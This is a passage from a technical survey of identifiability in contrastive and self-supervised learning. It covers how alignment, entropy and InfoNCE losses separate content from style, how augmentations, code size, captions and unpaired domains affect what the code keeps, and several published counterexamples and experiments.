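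4. The fourth condition provides a subset $A$ that contains $l$ and that the augmentation draws with positive probability. Given $A$, the density of $(c,s)$ is positive almost everywhere, and so is the density of new values close to the old ones. Real pairs therefore land in the region with positive probability.
5. So the codes differ on a set of pairs with positive probability, which contradicts the starting point.

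Hence every derivative of $h$ with respect to style is zero everywhere. A continuous path connects any two styles, so $h$ is a function of $c$ alone. The augmentations can be small. None has to turn a brown hare white in a single step, as long as the data contain hares of the colours in between.

The size of the dependence on style does not matter either. If $h = c + 0.1s$ and each augmentation adds standard normal noise to $s$, the mean squared difference between paired codes is 0.01. This is small but not zero, so the code is not an exact minimiser, and the proof covers only exact minimisers.

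Cai and colleagues prove the same conclusion by averaging. They study pictures with captions that may misstate some attributes, such as colour, and the attributes at risk play the role of style. Their assumption is stronger in one way, since a new value must be able to fall anywhere in an attribute's range and not just nearby. Redraw the style variables in turn, ignoring their old values, until every one of them is new, and call the result $s'$. The code stays the same at each step, so $h(c,s) = h(c,s')$, where $s'$ is independent of $s$. Taking the average over $s'$ gives

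$$h(c,s) = \mathbb{E}[h(c,s') \mid c],$$

and the right-hand side no longer contains $s$.

### How entropy prevents collapse

A single code spread evenly over an interval of width $w$ has entropy $\log w$. This is 0 for the interval from 0 to 1 and about $-0.69$ for half of it, and it tends to $-\infty$ as the interval shrinks to a point. A constant code has perfect alignment but an entropy of $-\infty$, so the combined loss rules it out. It also rules out $(c_1, c_1)$, whose entropy is $-\infty$ because the codes lie on a line, which has no area.

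Mixing some style into the codes could also spread them out, but it would worsen alignment and is unnecessary because content alone can fill the cube evenly. The percentile construction of Darmois, applied to the true content variables, gives a code that is equal across views and uniform on the cube, so both terms of the loss are zero. The uniform distribution is the only one on the unit cube with entropy as high as zero, so every minimiser must have perfectly aligned, uniformly distributed codes. By the argument above, perfect alignment means that the code is $h(c)$.

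The proof still has to show that $h$ is invertible. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) gives the intuition. Where an encoder flattens the data, the logarithm of its Jacobian determinant (the factor by which it stretches volume) falls to $-\infty$, which lowers the entropy. Where it folds the data over themselves, it maps different inputs to the same codes and leaves other parts of the space unused. von Kügelgen and colleagues prove the step formally using a proposition from Zimmermann and colleagues' *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021). By that proposition, a differentiable map on suitable spaces must be a bijection if it turns one positive, finite density into another.

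Cai and colleagues show that this step can fail with two or more content variables. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be two content variables, independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Treat $\sqrt{u_1}$ as a distance from the centre of a disc and $u_2$ as an angle, but let the angle run around the disc twice as $u_2$ goes from 0 to 1:

$$w(u_1,u_2) = \big(\sqrt{u_1}\cos(4\pi u_2),\; \sqrt{u_1}\sin(4\pi u_2)\big).$$

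The resulting points cover the disc evenly. A second smooth map, built from percentiles, spreads the disc evenly over the unit square. The composite map is smooth and locally invertible, and its output is uniform, yet it always gives $(u_1, u_2)$ and $(u_1, u_2 + \tfrac12)$ the same code. An encoder that applies this map to content and ignores style reaches the global minimum of the loss.

The intuition about folding breaks down because this map stretches as it folds. For a map with several inputs per code,

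$$H(h(c)) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log|\det J_h(c)|\big] - H(c \mid h(c)),$$

where the last term is the uncertainty about which content produced a given code. Here the map doubles areas everywhere, which adds $\log 2$, and each code has two equally likely sources, which takes $\log 2$ away. The entropy stays at its maximum of 0, with no unused room to reveal the fold.

Now suppose that objects with $u_2 < \tfrac12$ are hares and the rest are teapots. Every hare shares its code with a teapot. Recolouring an object would never change the answer of a classifier built on this code, but half of the classifier's answers would be wrong. In the original theorem, "no leakage" therefore holds for every minimiser, but "no content lost" holds only locally, meaning that around almost every content value, nearby values have different codes. For this reason, Cai and colleagues weakened their theorem from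 global to local recovery.

This problem cannot arise with a single content variable, because a smooth function on an interval can turn back only where its derivative is zero, and codes would pile up at that point. For more variables, Cai and colleagues show that $h$ is invertible if it is proper and its Jacobian determinant is never zero. Proper roughly means that content near the edge of its range gets a code near the edge of the cube. The double winding is not proper, because it maps content with $u_2$ close to 0 to the interior of the cube. Labels would also reveal a fold that merges classes, because no classifier on the code could fit them.

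The theorems for generative models and invertible encoders do not have this gap, because there the full map from true to learned hidden variables is a bijection. If two content values shared one content code, the style outputs for the two values would form two disjoint open sets that together fill the style space, which is impossible because that space is connected.

Some papers still don't reflect the correction. Timilsina and colleagues use the same proposition to argue that their learned generator is invertible, and *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) still describes shared factors as block-identifiable under alignment and entropy. Readers of a claim of block-identifiability for a non-invertible encoder should check how the proof establishes that $h$ is one-to-one.

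### How InfoNCE approximates the loss

Few practitioners compute the entropy of a code directly. A common choice is InfoNCE, the loss behind the image-representation method SimCLR. Training takes $K$ pictures at a time, makes two views of each, and asks which of the $K$ second views belongs to a given first view. If $\hat c_i$ and $\tilde c_i$ are the codes of the two views of picture $i$, the loss is

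$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{i=1}^K \log \frac{\exp\{\mathrm{sim}(\hat c_i,\tilde c_i)/\tau\}}{\sum_{j=1}^K \exp\{\mathrm{sim}(\hat c_i,\tilde c_j)/\tau\}}\right],$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near codes from far ones. If similarity is minus the squared distance and $\tau = 1$, each picture contributes

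$$\|\hat c_i - \tilde c_i\|^2 + \log \sum_{j=1}^K \exp\big\{-\|\hat c_i - \tilde c_j\|^2\big\}.$$

The first term is the alignment loss. The second is large when many other codes lie close to $\hat c_i$, so it penalises crowding. Wang and Isola introduced this reading of the loss as alignment plus uniformity in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020).

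The sum divided by $K$ is an average of Gaussian bumps centred on the codes in the batch, which is a standard estimate of the codes' density, up to a constant factor. The average logarithm of a density is minus its entropy, so less crowded codes have higher entropy. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use this link to entropy to conclude that InfoNCE isolates content as the number of pictures per batch grows. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) works through the link for models that predict the next state of an environment from an action.

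That conclusion is too strong, because the bumps do not get narrower as $K$ grows. Cai and colleagues point out that the large-batch limit contains averages over bumps of fixed width, not entropies, so it need not have the same minimisers as the entropy objective. A one-dimensional code between 0 and 1 shows how much the two objectives can differ. With $\tau = 1$, the bumps are about as wide as the whole interval. The crowding term, after subtracting $\log K$, is about $-0.15$ for evenly spread codes and about $-0.38$ if half the codes sit near 0 and half near 1. Minimising InfoNCE therefore favours the two clumps, which the entropy term would penalise heavily. At $\tau = 0.01$ the order reverses, with about $-1.8$ for the even spread and about $-0.69$ for the clumps.

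This difference does not affect the exclusion of style, at least when codes are bounded and the two views have the same distribution, as with two random augmentations. In the large-batch limit, the crowding term depends only on the overall distribution of codes. A function of content alone can match any such distribution, at least to arbitrary accuracy, while keeping the two views perfectly aligned. Encoding style therefore cannot lower the loss, and a smooth encoder that minimises the limiting loss encodes no style. How well the code preserves content is less certain.

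Some popular methods avoid comparisons with other pictures. Barlow Twins aligns the two views and makes the code's outputs uncorrelated. The ideal code from the entropy theorem also minimises the Barlow Twins loss, but von Kügelgen and colleagues caution that a code that minimises this loss may not be ideal. For instance, if $c_1$ is standard normal, $c_1$ and $c_1^2$ are uncorrelated, so a code made of these two numbers would minimise the loss but contain nothing about $c_2$. BYOL and SimSiam prevent collapse through the design of the network and its updates, and von Kügelgen and colleagues leave open whether these methods have any link to entropy.

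### A test on synthetic data

von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theory on data for which they knew the true hidden variables. They drew five content variables and five style variables from normal distributions and passed all ten through a random three-layer network, which served as the mixing function. In the second view, each style variable changed with a set probability, by the addition of normal noise. A seven-layer encoder with five outputs then trained on the pairs for 300,000 steps, using InfoNCE with $\tau = 1$ and $K = 6{,}144$.

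They tested what the code contained by using nonlinear regression to predict the true variables from it. They report $R^2$, the share of a variable's variance that the regression predicts. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The table gives means over three runs. The last column is calculated from the experiment's design, as explained below.

| Chance that a style variable changes | Dependence among hidden variables | Content $R^2$ | Style $R^2$ | Style $R^2$ for a code without leakage |
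|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.75 | None | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.75 | Within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.75 | As above, and content causes style | 0.99 | 0.80 | About 0.83 |

The code kept nearly all of the content in every setting. A linear regression did almost as well, with $R^2$ between 0.97 and 1.00, so the code was close to a linear function of content. The theorem does not guarantee this near-linearity, and a code that wound around twice would rule it out. In these runs, training did not find the folded solutions that the theory permits.

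The style score of 0.80 looks like a failure, but a perfect code would score about the same. In that setting, style follows

$$s = a + Bc + \text{noise},$$

where the entries of the matrix $B$ are random with variance 1. Each content variable has an expected variance of 5, and each style variable receives a contribution from all five, so content adds $5 \times 5 = 25$ to the expected variance of a style variable. The noise adds 5. Anyone who knew the content exactly, and nothing else, could therefore predict roughly $25/30 \approx 0.83$ of the variance in style. So the score of 0.80 need not mean leakage.

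The smaller score of 0.37 is the one that clearly shows leakage, because style is independent of content in that setting and a code without leakage would score 0. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute the leakage to correlations among the five content variables, which make them behave almost like fewer variables and leave the encoder spare capacity that it fills with style. The last setting has the same correlations within content, so leakage may also account for part of its 0.80. A better check would regress the noise in the equation above on the code, since a code without leakage cannot predict that noise.

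Cai and colleagues found the same pattern in a similar experiment with ten attributes. Captions omitted two and randomly altered another two, so only six were reliably shared. When the attributes were independent, the code predicted the four unshared ones with $R^2$ of at most 0.01. When they were correlated, $R^2$ rose to between 0.53 and 0.68. Given how the correlations were drawn, the six shared attributes alone should predict any other with an average $R^2$ of 0.6, so these scores are not evidence of leakage.

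## Choosing the augmentations and the size of the code

An aligned code keeps whatever the two views always share, whether or not it affects the label, so the choice of augmentations determines what counts as content. Recolouring every picture turns colour into style, even when the task is to tell flower species apart by colour. The background becomes content if no augmentation changes it, even when it has nothing to do with the label. A robust classifier therefore needs augmentations that change every variable an attacker might change and preserve everything that determines the label.

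### What different augmentations keep

von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on Causal3DIdent, the set of rendered pictures that contains the camouflaged hares. Each picture shows one of seven objects: a teapot, hare, dragon, cow, armadillo, horse or head. Ten other variables describe the object's position, rotation and hue, the hue of the background, and the spotlight's hue and position. The object's own position, rotation and hue depend partly on its class, while the background and spotlight do not.

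They made paired views both by editing the pixels, as practitioners do, and by changing chosen latents and rendering the scene again, which requires the renderer. They then trained an image network with eight outputs using InfoNCE, and fitted a linear classifier to predict the object from the code. Chance accuracy is 1/7, or about 0.14.

| Edit to the pixels | Class accuracy | Background hue $R^2$ | Spotlight position $R^2$ | Class accuracy when the matching latents change instead |
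|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Large crops (80–100% of the area) | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Small crops (8–100% of the area) | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotation and colour distortion | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

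Changing the latents gave perfect accuracy every time, as the theory predicts, because the class never changed. Editing pixels gave perfect accuracy only when crops and colour distortion were combined. With small crops alone, the code contained almost nothing but the background hue, and the classifier did no better than guessing. The crops had not destroyed the class, since adding colour distortion to the same crops gave an accuracy of 1.00. Colour distortion made the background hue unreliable, so the network had to encode something else that the views shared.

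von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that crops and colour distortion together isolate class as the only content. Their own numbers don't support this. The code from small crops and colour distortion predicts the spotlight's position with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and class cannot explain that, because the spotlight's position is independent of class. Neither edit alters the shading on the object, so the lighting counts as content. A classifier built on this code could be perfect on ordinary pictures and still change its answer when someone moves the lamp.

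The effects of several augmentations also don't just add up. When rotation was added to small crops and colour distortion, the share of background hue that a linear regression could predict rose from 0.00 to 0.34, even though colour distortion was still in use.

They repeated the experiment on more than a million real images of objects on a robotic arm. Colour distortion again removed colour more than position. No code predicted the object's shape with an $R^2$ above 0.03, but even a network trained with the true values reached only 0.25 on unedited images, so the experiment provides little evidence about class.

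### Why editing pixels is not the same as changing latents

Editing a picture may produce one that the renderer never could. Causal3DIdent describes an object's colour by a single number, its hue, but colour distortion produces combinations that typically take three numbers to describe. The edited pictures therefore vary in more ways than the original latents do, and any extra variation that both views share can enter the code in place of class.

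Edits also tend to change several latents together. Rotating a whole picture by 90 degrees rotates the object and also moves it, for example from the top right corner to the top left. The object's distance from the centre stays the same, so a code can keep that distance as content even though position and rotation both change. Such linked changes violate the theorem's requirement that an edit can move the style to any nearby value.

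The remaining problem is that class is a poor way to tell pictures apart. Picking the right picture out of 1,024, as InfoNCE requires, takes 10 bits of information. Seven equally common classes supply at most $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits, while a background hue that the network can read to one part in a thousand supplies about 10. A network that has learned to encode the hue therefore gains little from also learning the class. An exact entropy term would rule out a code that depends on hue alone, but InfoNCE penalises such a code much less.

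*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) recounts a 2021 experiment in which Chen and colleagues built data sets with competing features. They found that a few bits of an easy shared feature could completely prevent a network from learning the others, which researchers call feature suppression. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) explains that if one feature can spread the codes evenly, encoding that feature alone can minimise the uniformity term of the loss, and so can encoding a different one. The loss therefore does not favour the feature that determines the label.

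*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), which applies the idea to diagnosing leukaemia, defines suppression relative to a chosen list of target features, so a code that suppresses no features on one list may suppress several on another. Someone building a content classifier should therefore list the features that must survive before training, rather than infer them afterwards from the code.

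### How large the code should be

The theorem for ordinary encoders assumes that the code has exactly as many outputs as there are content variables. Nobody knows that number for photographs, and it changes with the augmentations. Von Kügelgen and colleagues varied the size of the code in the synthetic experiment with five content variables to see what happens when the size is wrong.

If the code is too small, it keeps a mixture of some of the content and loses the rest. With five independent content variables, a code with one output predicted about 20% of their variance, which is one variable's share. When the variables were correlated, one output predicted about 40%, and three outputs predicted nearly all of it. The training loss does not depend on labels, so the code may not keep the content that determines the label.

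If the code is too large, style fills the spare outputs. Suppose that content already has the outputs it needs, and that the encoder writes $a s$ into a spare one, where $s$ is a style variable independent of content. Let $v$ be the mean squared difference in $s$ between views, and let $\lambda$ be the weight on alignment. The terms of the entropy loss that depend on $a$ are

$$\lambda v a^2 - \log a,$$

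which are smallest at $a^2 = 1/(2\lambda v)$. Raising the weight shrinks the style in the code but never removes it.

InfoNCE excludes style more easily, because a small amount of style relieves crowding only in proportion to $a^2$. In the squared-distance version from the previous section, with a large batch and $s$ standard normal in both views with a correlation of 0.5 (so $v = 1$), the best value of $a$ is about 0.56 at $\lambda = 1$ and zero for $\lambda \geq 2$. A very convoluted function of content could also fill the spare output, but style is a simpler way to fill it.

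Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*, turned this into a tuning rule. During training, they raise the weight after each step by an amount proportional to how far the alignment loss exceeds a small tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta \max(0,\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} - \epsilon),$$

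where $\eta$ sets the speed. They tried it on small coloured shapes, with shape as content and with colour, size, orientation and position as style. At the standard weight, SimCLR codes predicted style with an average $R^2$ of 0.75 under weak augmentations and 0.38 under strong ones. With the rule, the averages fell to 0.08 and 0.04, and the codes still predicted shape perfectly.

A low average $R^2$ can hide a factor that is still predictable from the code. At the standard weight, the size of the shape remained perfectly predictable under strong augmentations. With VICReg, which regularises the covariance of the codes, the rule lowered the average to 0.13 under strong augmentations, but the $R^2$ for size was still 0.53.

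For a robust classifier, making the code too small is usually less dangerous than making it too large, because lost accuracy shows up on ordinary test data, while leaked style may not show up until the style changes. A sensible approach is therefore to start with a large code, raise the alignment weight until paired codes are nearly identical, and check that accuracy has not dropped.

The guarantee covers only the final code, but many practitioners classify from a wider layer just before it, which can be more accurate. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Eastwood and colleagues measured 68.1% accuracy from SimCLR's earlier layer and 56.5% from the final code. The earlier layer can also retain style, however. In the Causal3DIdent experiment with small crops and colour distortion, the $R^2$ for background hue was 0.02 in the final code and 0.58 one layer earlier.

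### Keeping style in its own block

Someone who trains an encoder before knowing the task may not want to throw colour away. Eastwood and colleagues keep it in a separate part of the code. With two augmentations, colour distortion and rotation, they make three kinds of pair:

- Both the colour distortion and the rotation differ between the views, so only content is shared.
- The views have the same colour distortion but different rotations, so they share content and colour.
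- The views have the same rotation but different colour distortions, so they share content and rotation.

The code has a block for each kind of pair, and training aligns each block on its own pairs. Alignment alone would let all three blocks store content. An entropy term on the whole code penalises such copies, and a separate entropy term on the content block ensures that content is stored there.

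According to their theorem, the content block identifies content as a whole, and each style block identifies one style variable. The theorem requires content and the augmented style variables to be independent. This holds if they were already independent, or if the augmentation replaces the old style completely, for example by giving each object a random new colour. If the augmentation only shifts a colour that depends on the object, which Eastwood and colleagues consider the most realistic case, recovering the style variables seems infeasible. The proof also relies on the proposition that Cai and colleagues showed to be faulty, so with several content variables the content block may still give different contents the same code.

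An experiment on ImageNet used one style block for crops and flips and another for appearance changes. Training SimCLR this way from scratch raised the final code's average score on 13 other tasks from 47.9 to 50.6, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 56.5% to 49.0%. In the earlier layer, the average on the other tasks fell from 68.9 to 62.6.

For robustness, the advantage of separate blocks is that one can decide what counts as style after training the encoder. If colour turns out to matter for the label, the classifier can use the colour block without a new encoder, but it then loses its protection against recolouring. A classifier that must ignore all style should use only the content block.

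### Recovering the geometry of the latents

A researcher who wants distances in the code to match distances between the true latents needs quite different pairs. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, state the requirement as a diversity condition. For almost every picture with latents $z$, the second view must be able to land in every region of latent space that the data occupy. If $P_Z$ is the distribution of latents in the data and $P_{\tilde Z \mid z}$ is their distribution in the second view, then

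$$P_{\tilde Z \mid z}(A) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P_Z(A) = 0 \quad \text{for every region } A.$$

Pairs with fixed content violate this condition by design. An image of a hare can be paired only with recoloured versions of itself, so no pair connects it to the region of latent space that contains teapots.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that fixed content does more than leave the geometry undetermined. Let the latents lie on a sphere, with $z = (u, v)$, where $u$ stays fixed within a pair and $v$ varies. Compare a code equal to $z$ with one that shrinks $v$ slightly:

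$$h(u,v) = \frac{(u, \beta v)}{\|(u, \beta v)\|}, \qquad \beta < 1.$$

For $u = 0.6$, $v = (0.8, 0)$ and $\tilde v = (0, 0.8)$, the similarity of the two codes is 0.36 if $\beta = 1$ and about 0.41 if $\beta = 0.9$. Crowding hardly changes when $\beta$ is close to 1, so the distorted code has a lower loss than any code that preserves distances.

In their experiments the latents were points on a sphere, and they used linear regression to try to recover all three coordinates. When every coordinate varied within pairs, $R^2$ was at least 0.99 for all five mixing functions. When they fixed one coordinate within pairs, $R^2$ fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the functions and to 0.72 for the fifth. Encoders built to mirror the mixing function raised it to at least 0.88. Choosing comparison pictures with the same value of the fixed coordinate gave 0.60 to 0.65.

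For a content classifier, the distortion is mostly helpful, because shrinking $v$ shrinks style. The codes may also have kept their content despite the low scores. A code equal to the fixed coordinate alone would score about 1/3, because it would predict one of three uncorrelated coordinates. If a code stored the same coordinate along a winding curve, its score under linear regression could be close to zero.

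### Making single content factors identifiable

A block-identified content code may still mix its factors, which becomes a problem if someone later decides that horizontal position should not affect the label. If one output held only horizontal position, they could delete it. Smith shows how to design augmentations that make this possible.

The idea is to let content fluctuate around a stable average and to control the size of the fluctuations. Give each picture a recorded strength $t$, and make many views of it by jittering the figure's horizontal position with variance $\sigma_1^2$ and its vertical position with variance $\sigma_2^2$, independently. An encoder that outputs $(\text{horizontal}+\text{vertical})/\sqrt2$ and $(\text{horizontal}-\text{vertical})/\sqrt2$ has two outputs whose covariance across the views of one picture is

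$$\tfrac12(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2).$$

If the two variances are equal, the covariance is zero in every picture, and the mixture fits the data as well as the true positions do, just as the rotated code did for unpaired pictures. Making one variance always twice the other doesn't help, because a learner can rescale one position and then mix the two.

Let $\sigma_1^2 = e^{t}$ and $\sigma_2^2 = e^{2t}$. At $t = 0$ both variances are 1 and the covariance is still zero. At $t = 1$ the variances are 2.72 and 7.39, and the covariance is about $-2.34$. No single rescaling can bring the covariance to zero for all pictures, because the ratio of the variances changes with $t$. A learner whose outputs must be independent within each picture therefore cannot output the mixture.

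Smith calls the slopes of the log-variances, here 1 and 2, variance fingerprints. The theorem covers factors that are normally distributed and independent within each picture. Factors with different fingerprints are individually identifiable, up to order, scale and shift, but those that share a fingerprint are identifiable only as a block.

On pictures of simple shapes, varying the strengths of the augmentations raised the average correlation between single outputs and the true factors from 0.837 to 0.932. The factors could be predicted from the whole code about as well as before. Doubling the spread of strengths lowered the correlation to 0.579, perhaps because the shifts had become too large. The augmentations targeted factors that Smith already knew, and the experiments did not include natural photographs.

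The method needs its own loss. Ordinary alignment would treat the jittered position as style and push it out of the code.

### Symptoms of a wrong choice

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy is near guessing, but the code predicts an irrelevant variable almost perfectly | No augmentation changes that variable | Add one that does |
| Class accuracy is low in the code but much higher one layer earlier | The code is too small, or each batch has too few pictures | Enlarge the code or the batch |
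| The code changes with a style that the augmentations cover | The code is too large, or the alignment weight is too low | Raise the weight, then shrink the code |
| The code changes with a style that the augmentations do not cover | That style counts as content | Add an augmentation for it |
| Class accuracy falls as the alignment weight rises | The augmentations sometimes change or hide the content | Weaken them |
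| The whole code predicts every factor, but no single output does | The pairs identify content only as a block | Vary recorded strengths, if single factors matter |

Most of these checks need known values for the variables. Without them, a practitioner can look at which images the encoder places close together. *CytoNet* (2025), which presents a model of the human cerebral cortex, does this for a SimCLR encoder trained on microscope images of brain tissue. For four randomly chosen patches, the nearest neighbours mostly shared tissue structure and blood vessels, and often came from a different brain area. Four patches are too few to measure how often this happens, but enough to suggest which variable the next augmentation should change.

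## Separating content from style without augmented pairs

An augmentation can remove only a style that someone knows how to edit. In the Causal3DIdent experiment, the code still contained the lamp's position after training with crops and colour distortion, and no simple operation on pixels can move a lamp. But a caption of the scene would probably not mention the lamp, and another collection of pictures might have different lighting. Captions and extra sensors provide ready-made pairs. Separate collections are unpaired, and they constrain the code much less than the published theorems suggest.

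### Pairs from two modalities

Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, extended the paired-view theorem to two modalities, or kinds of data, such as images and text. Each modality has its own mixing function and its own private variables:

$$x_1 = f_1(c, s, m_1), \qquad x_2 = f_2(c, \tilde s, m_2).$$

For a picture and its caption, $m_1$ could be the lighting and $m_2$ the phrasing. Style influences both the picture and the caption but may differ between them, as when the caption names a colour only roughly. Training uses one encoder per modality and the same combination of alignment and entropy as for augmented pairs.

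The codes leave out the private variables. If the picture's code changed when the lamp moved, it would no longer match the caption's code, which doesn't depend on the lamp. The codes also leave out style, for the same reason as with augmented pairs.

According to the theorem, both encoders block-identify content. But the double-winding map of Cai and colleagues is a counterexample here too, because both encoders can fold content in the same way. The theorem also assumes that $f_2$ is invertible, so the caption must determine every content variable. The word "hare" does not determine ear length, though a classifier that only names the animal does not need it.

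Daunhawer and colleagues tested the theorem on rendered scenes with captions that state the object's shape and rough position. The captions also name its colour, using one of three randomly chosen palettes. The code kept shape and position once it had three or four outputs. At every size, the code mostly discarded the object's rotation, the lamp's position and the background colour.

Larger codes also contained the object's colour, partly because colour depended on position in these scenes. Which of five types of phrasing a caption used could be predicted from the text code with 48–80% accuracy. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, whereas the theorem assumes continuous variables. In a separate simulation, the codes never predicted the private variables, but style leaked into them, as with paired views, when variables were correlated within content and within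 style. The codes then predicted style with an average $R^2$ of 0.56, even though style was independent of content.

Daunhawer and colleagues conclude that a code with no size limit can include anything the two modalities share, however loosely. Pairing images with captions is therefore good at removing what people rarely mention, such as lighting, and worse at removing colour, which they mention more often. If people reliably mention the beach behind a dog in their captions, the beach counts as content.

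### Several partial views

Adding a third view can narrow down the hidden variables that all the views share. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) allows each view to depend on only some of the hidden variables. Suppose a photograph depends on shape, position, colour and lighting, a depth scan on shape and position, and a caption on shape and colour. The photograph and the scan share shape and position, and the photograph and the caption share shape and colour, but all three share only shape. After training on all three, the photograph's encoder can extract a representation of shape from the photograph alone.

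Content is therefore relative to a set of views. Colour is content for the photograph and caption, but style for the photograph and scan. Four views have eleven combinations of two or more, and training separate encoders for each combination would take a lot of compute. Yao and colleagues instead train one encoder per view and give each combination a set of on/off switches, which select the outputs its views share. Training keeps as many switches on as possible while keeping the selected outputs aligned across views. Users therefore don't need to know the size of each shared block, although the theorem still requires them to know the number of variables behind each view.

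The views must show the same object at the same moment, and each view must determine all the variables that generate it. Extra sensors do not help with a nuisance that affects all of them, such as an object's position if every sensor records it.

### Captions that mention different things

Captions of the same picture rarely cover the same details. *SmartCLIP* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a teddy bear on a chair. One caption mentions the bear and a pen, and another mentions the bear and the chair. CLIP, a widely used pair of image and text encoders, aligns a picture with its whole caption. If the picture's representation aligned exactly with both captions, it would keep only the bear.

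Their model gives each caption a mask $m$ of zeros and ones that selects part of the picture's content:

$$z_{\text{text}} = m \odot z_{\text{image}}.$$

With the concepts ordered bear, chair, pen, the masks are $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,1,0)$. The learner estimates a mask from each caption, keeps it as small as possible, and aligns only the part it selects. By the paper's theorem, this identifies both the union of the selected blocks, which here is all three concepts, and their intersection, which is the bear, even if no caption mentions the bear alone.

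The theorem assumes that every mask can occur with every content. This assumption fails if people write "a white hare" for a white hare but only "a hare" for a brown one, because the mask then depends on the colour. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail when some pictures have few captions.

They fine-tuned CLIP on about a million pictures with long captions. The larger of their two models ranked the correct caption first for 63.9% of the photographs in the Flickr30k collection, compared with 53.4% for Long-CLIP, an earlier method for long captions. They also classified pictures by comparing the pictures' codes with those of the class names. The new model beat the original CLIP on five of nine data sets but was less accurate on ImageNet (72.5% against 75.3%). None of these tests changes style while holding content fixed, so they provide little evidence about leakage.

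A text encoder can also misread a caption even when the shared block is identified. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes encoders that align perfectly with pictures but ignore how words combine. Such an encoder rightly gives the same code to "a white cat and a black dog play" and "a black dog and a white cat play". But it also gives that code to "a white dog and a black cat play", which describes a different scene, and to other captions formed by taking the word at each position from either sentence. In other examples, the encoder confuses "flowers" with "no flowers".

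Perfect alignment is possible here only if the training data lacks the misread captions. If pictures of white dogs with black cats regularly came with correct captions, the encoder would have to give those captions a different code. This is therefore another case of missing combinations.

Chen and colleagues measured how well a classifier could tell CLIP's codes for correct captions from its codes for altered ones, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). For swapped words, the score was 1.06 after ordinary training and 1.91 after training that used altered captions as negative examples. On the usual definition of this scale, 1.06 corresponds to about 24% errors, so CLIP's codes still partly distinguished the captions after ordinary training. A classifier that learns its classes from labels and takes only the picture's code as input does not use the text encoder.

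### Matching the distributions of unpaired domains

Sometimes pairs are impossible to collect. A wild hare can't be photographed in exactly the same pose in summer and in winter, but separate collections of summer and winter photographs are easy to find. Each collection is a domain, with its own distribution of styles. *Multi-domain image generation and translation with identifiability guarantees* (2023) notes that infinitely many joint distributions fit the same separate collections, so identifying the right one requires further assumptions. The usual assumption is that content has the same distribution in every domain.

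Let $c$ be standard normal in both seasons, and let $s$ be independent of it, with mean 0 in summer, mean 2 in winter and variance 1 in both. Distribution matching means looking for a code that has the same distribution in both domains. Consider three candidates:

1. The true content $c$ is standard normal in both seasons, so it passes.
2. The rotated code $(c+s)/\sqrt2$ has mean 0 in summer and about 1.41 in winter, so it fails. It had passed every test on a single collection.
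3. The curved code $c + (s-1)^2$ passes. The variable $s-1$ has mean $-1$ in summer and $+1$ in winter, and squaring removes the difference.

The curved code leaks style, since changing the style from 1 to 3 raises the code by 4. Matching alone is therefore not enough for these two domains.

Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, also require the learned content code to be independent of the learned style code within each domain. In this example, that removes the curved code. The winter density of a picture divided by its summer density is

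$$\frac{p_{\text{winter}}(c,s)}{p_{\text{summer}}(c,s)} = e^{2s-2},$$

because the density of $c$ cancels. If the learned codes $\hat c$ and $\hat s$ pass both tests, the density of $\hat c$ cancels as well, so the same ratio depends only on $\hat s$. Hence $\hat s$ determines $s$ and, being a single number, contains nothing else. The content code must then be independent of $s$. For each style it is a rising or falling function of $c$, and it must have the same distribution for every style, so it is the same function each time. It contains no style.

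### How different the domains must be

This argument breaks down with more variables. Suppose that brightness $s_1$ and warmth $s_2$ are independent and both rise by 2 from summer to winter. Their difference has the same distribution in both seasons, so the code

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt2} + \frac{s_1 - s_2}{2}$$

is standard normal in both. A style code made of $s_1+s_2$ and $c/\sqrt2-(s_1-s_2)/2$ is independent of it, so the pair passes both tests even though the content code leaks. The domains need to differ in more ways.

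*Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2022) requires $2n_s+1$ domains for $n_s$ style variables, so brightness and warmth need five. The first and second derivatives of each style variable's log-density give $2n_s$ numbers, and each domain after the first supplies one condition on these numbers. For normally distributed styles, changing only the means is never enough, because the second derivatives stay the same. All hidden variables must also be independent within each domain. Under these conditions, each style variable can be identified separately from the data.

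Content is harder. Let content consist of two independent standard normal variables, and let the code rotate them by an angle equal to the style:

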